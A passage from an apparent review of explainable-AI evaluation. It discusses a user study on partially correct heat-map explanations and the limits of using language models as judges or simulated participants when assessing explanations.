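| 70% against 85% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | −0.51 |
| 55% against 70% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | −0.15 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because its interval includes both no loss and a loss of more than 0.10, the size the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A loss of 0.10 means two extra errors in 20 trials.

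Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a drop in accuracy of 0.10 or more. They took this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. The data fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that accuracy fell steadily until it reached chance. The drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were about the same size, and accuracy at 70% was already 0.544, so a further drop of 0.10 would have taken it below chance.

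Participants differed in ways the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants were right on at least 80% of the test trials, while many others stayed near chance. When explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody was right on more than 75% of the trials. Fully correct explanations therefore made it possible for some people to do well, but didn't guarantee it. The heat map shows where to look, but a reader still has to work out that the curve's peaks and valleys are what matter. When asked what the classifier had used, 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighting, not the curve.

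People who predicted accurately did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 people who did best with fully correct explanations, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heat map without understanding the classifier, while others may have understood it but struggled to put an abstract pattern into words.

Participants' ratings of the explanations fell much less than their performance did as the explanations became less correct. When the explanations were 100% correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the classifier worked. This fell to 40% of participants when the explanations were 70% correct, and to 37% when they were 55% correct, where participants' accuracy was close to guessing. Ratings correlated with participants' accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the explanations were fully correct,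 but the correlations were mostly near zero at the other levels.

Part of that drop was unavoidable. Guessing on 20 trials produces a standard deviation of 0.11 in accuracy, and the two lowest groups had 0.13, so the differences in their scores were mostly luck, which ratings couldn't track. The 85% group is better evidence that ratings fail to track accuracy when explanations are slightly wrong, because its accuracy varied more and most of the correlations were still near zero.

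The experiment is informative because it was tightly controlled, but this also limits how far its results apply. It used a simulated classifier that was always right instead of a trained model, so an accurate explanation of the classifier was also an accurate explanation of the task. That wouldn't be true of a real model that had learned a shortcut. Real attributions can also be wrong in ways other than being shifted sideways, and nobody knows what overlap would correspond to a given score on a removal test. Every group saw some explanation, so the study didn't test whether a 55% correct explanation is better or worse than none.

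### Language models as judges

To avoid the cost of studies with people, some researchers ask language models to judge explanations instead. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of models trained on tabular data. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, the counterfactual method DiCE, and two global methods. They prompted GPT-5.4 to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. This produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

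To check GPT-5.4's ratings, 48 people rated explanations for one prediction task, whether a telephone customer would leave. The comparison used four text explanations, two from SHAP and two from DiCE. Across 32 pairs of average ratings, one pair for each combination of explanation and quality, the rank correlation between people and GPT-5.4 was 0.69.

This correlation mixes agreement about how the qualities differ with agreement about how the explanations differ. Suppose people and GPT-5.4 both gave every explanation about 6 for clarity and about 3 for actionability. Their ratings would correlate strongly even though they did not distinguish between explanations. Choosing between methods requires agreement within each quality, where there are only four explanations to compare. Those correlations ranged from −0.89 for actionability to 1.00 for simplicity and transparency. The correlation for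 faithfulness was 0.80, but a random ordering of four items does at least that well one time in six. Fleischhauer and colleagues call these separate results exploratory for the same reason.

The participants could judge only whether an explanation was plausible, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that GPT-5.4 can recognise a faithful one. GPT-5.4 was also limited to judging plausibility. It received a description of the task, the model's output, some of the feature values and the explanation, but it never tested what happened when a feature changed.

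GPT-5.4 was given the name of the explanation method and the type of model. SHAP's faithfulness ratings averaged 2.2 points higher than LIME's, and explanations of logistic regression averaged 0.8 points higher than explanations of neural networks. GPT-5.4 could have produced both patterns from descriptions of these methods and models in its training data. A simple test would be to hide the names.

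When Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with a removal test, the correlation was −0.13. If the ratings and the test both measured faithfulness, the correlation should have been clearly positive. The ratings did correlate with measures of stability, at 0.66 to 0.75, but this may only be because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

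The ratings also depend on which model is the judge. For faithfulness, the pairwise correlations between ratings from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. For how understandable the explanation was overall, the correlation was 0.67 between GPT-5.4 and Claude, but −0.02 between Claude and Mistral. Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using such ratings to screen many explanations and decide which ones to study with people, not to replace those studies.

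### Language models as stand-ins in simulation tests

A language model can also replace the participant in forward simulation. This seems safer than asking for ratings, because each prediction is either right or wrong. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. A language model read examples of a classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted its outputs on new texts. The explanations included LIME attributions, written reasons, and lists of concepts the classifier had learned.

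The explanations made little difference. On several datasets, the language model matched the classifier's answer more than 70% of the time when given only the task description and the class names. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a language model that always gave the right answer would have matched it only 50% of the time. The language model therefore reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four language models and lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B.

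An evaluator can replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1" to stop the language model from solving the task directly, but Poché and colleagues show that this creates another shortcut. Their control explanation only named the predicted class, for example by pairing "Class 1" with the word "surgeon". It beat every real concept method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a control in any test with hidden class names and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

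Running the same test on people is a more direct check. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models in its simulation experiments. People who already know the task can also answer without using the explanation, which is why Baer and colleagues chose meaningless curves. A language model has far more prior knowledge of most tasks than any participant, so it will be harder to design a task on which it needs the explanation.
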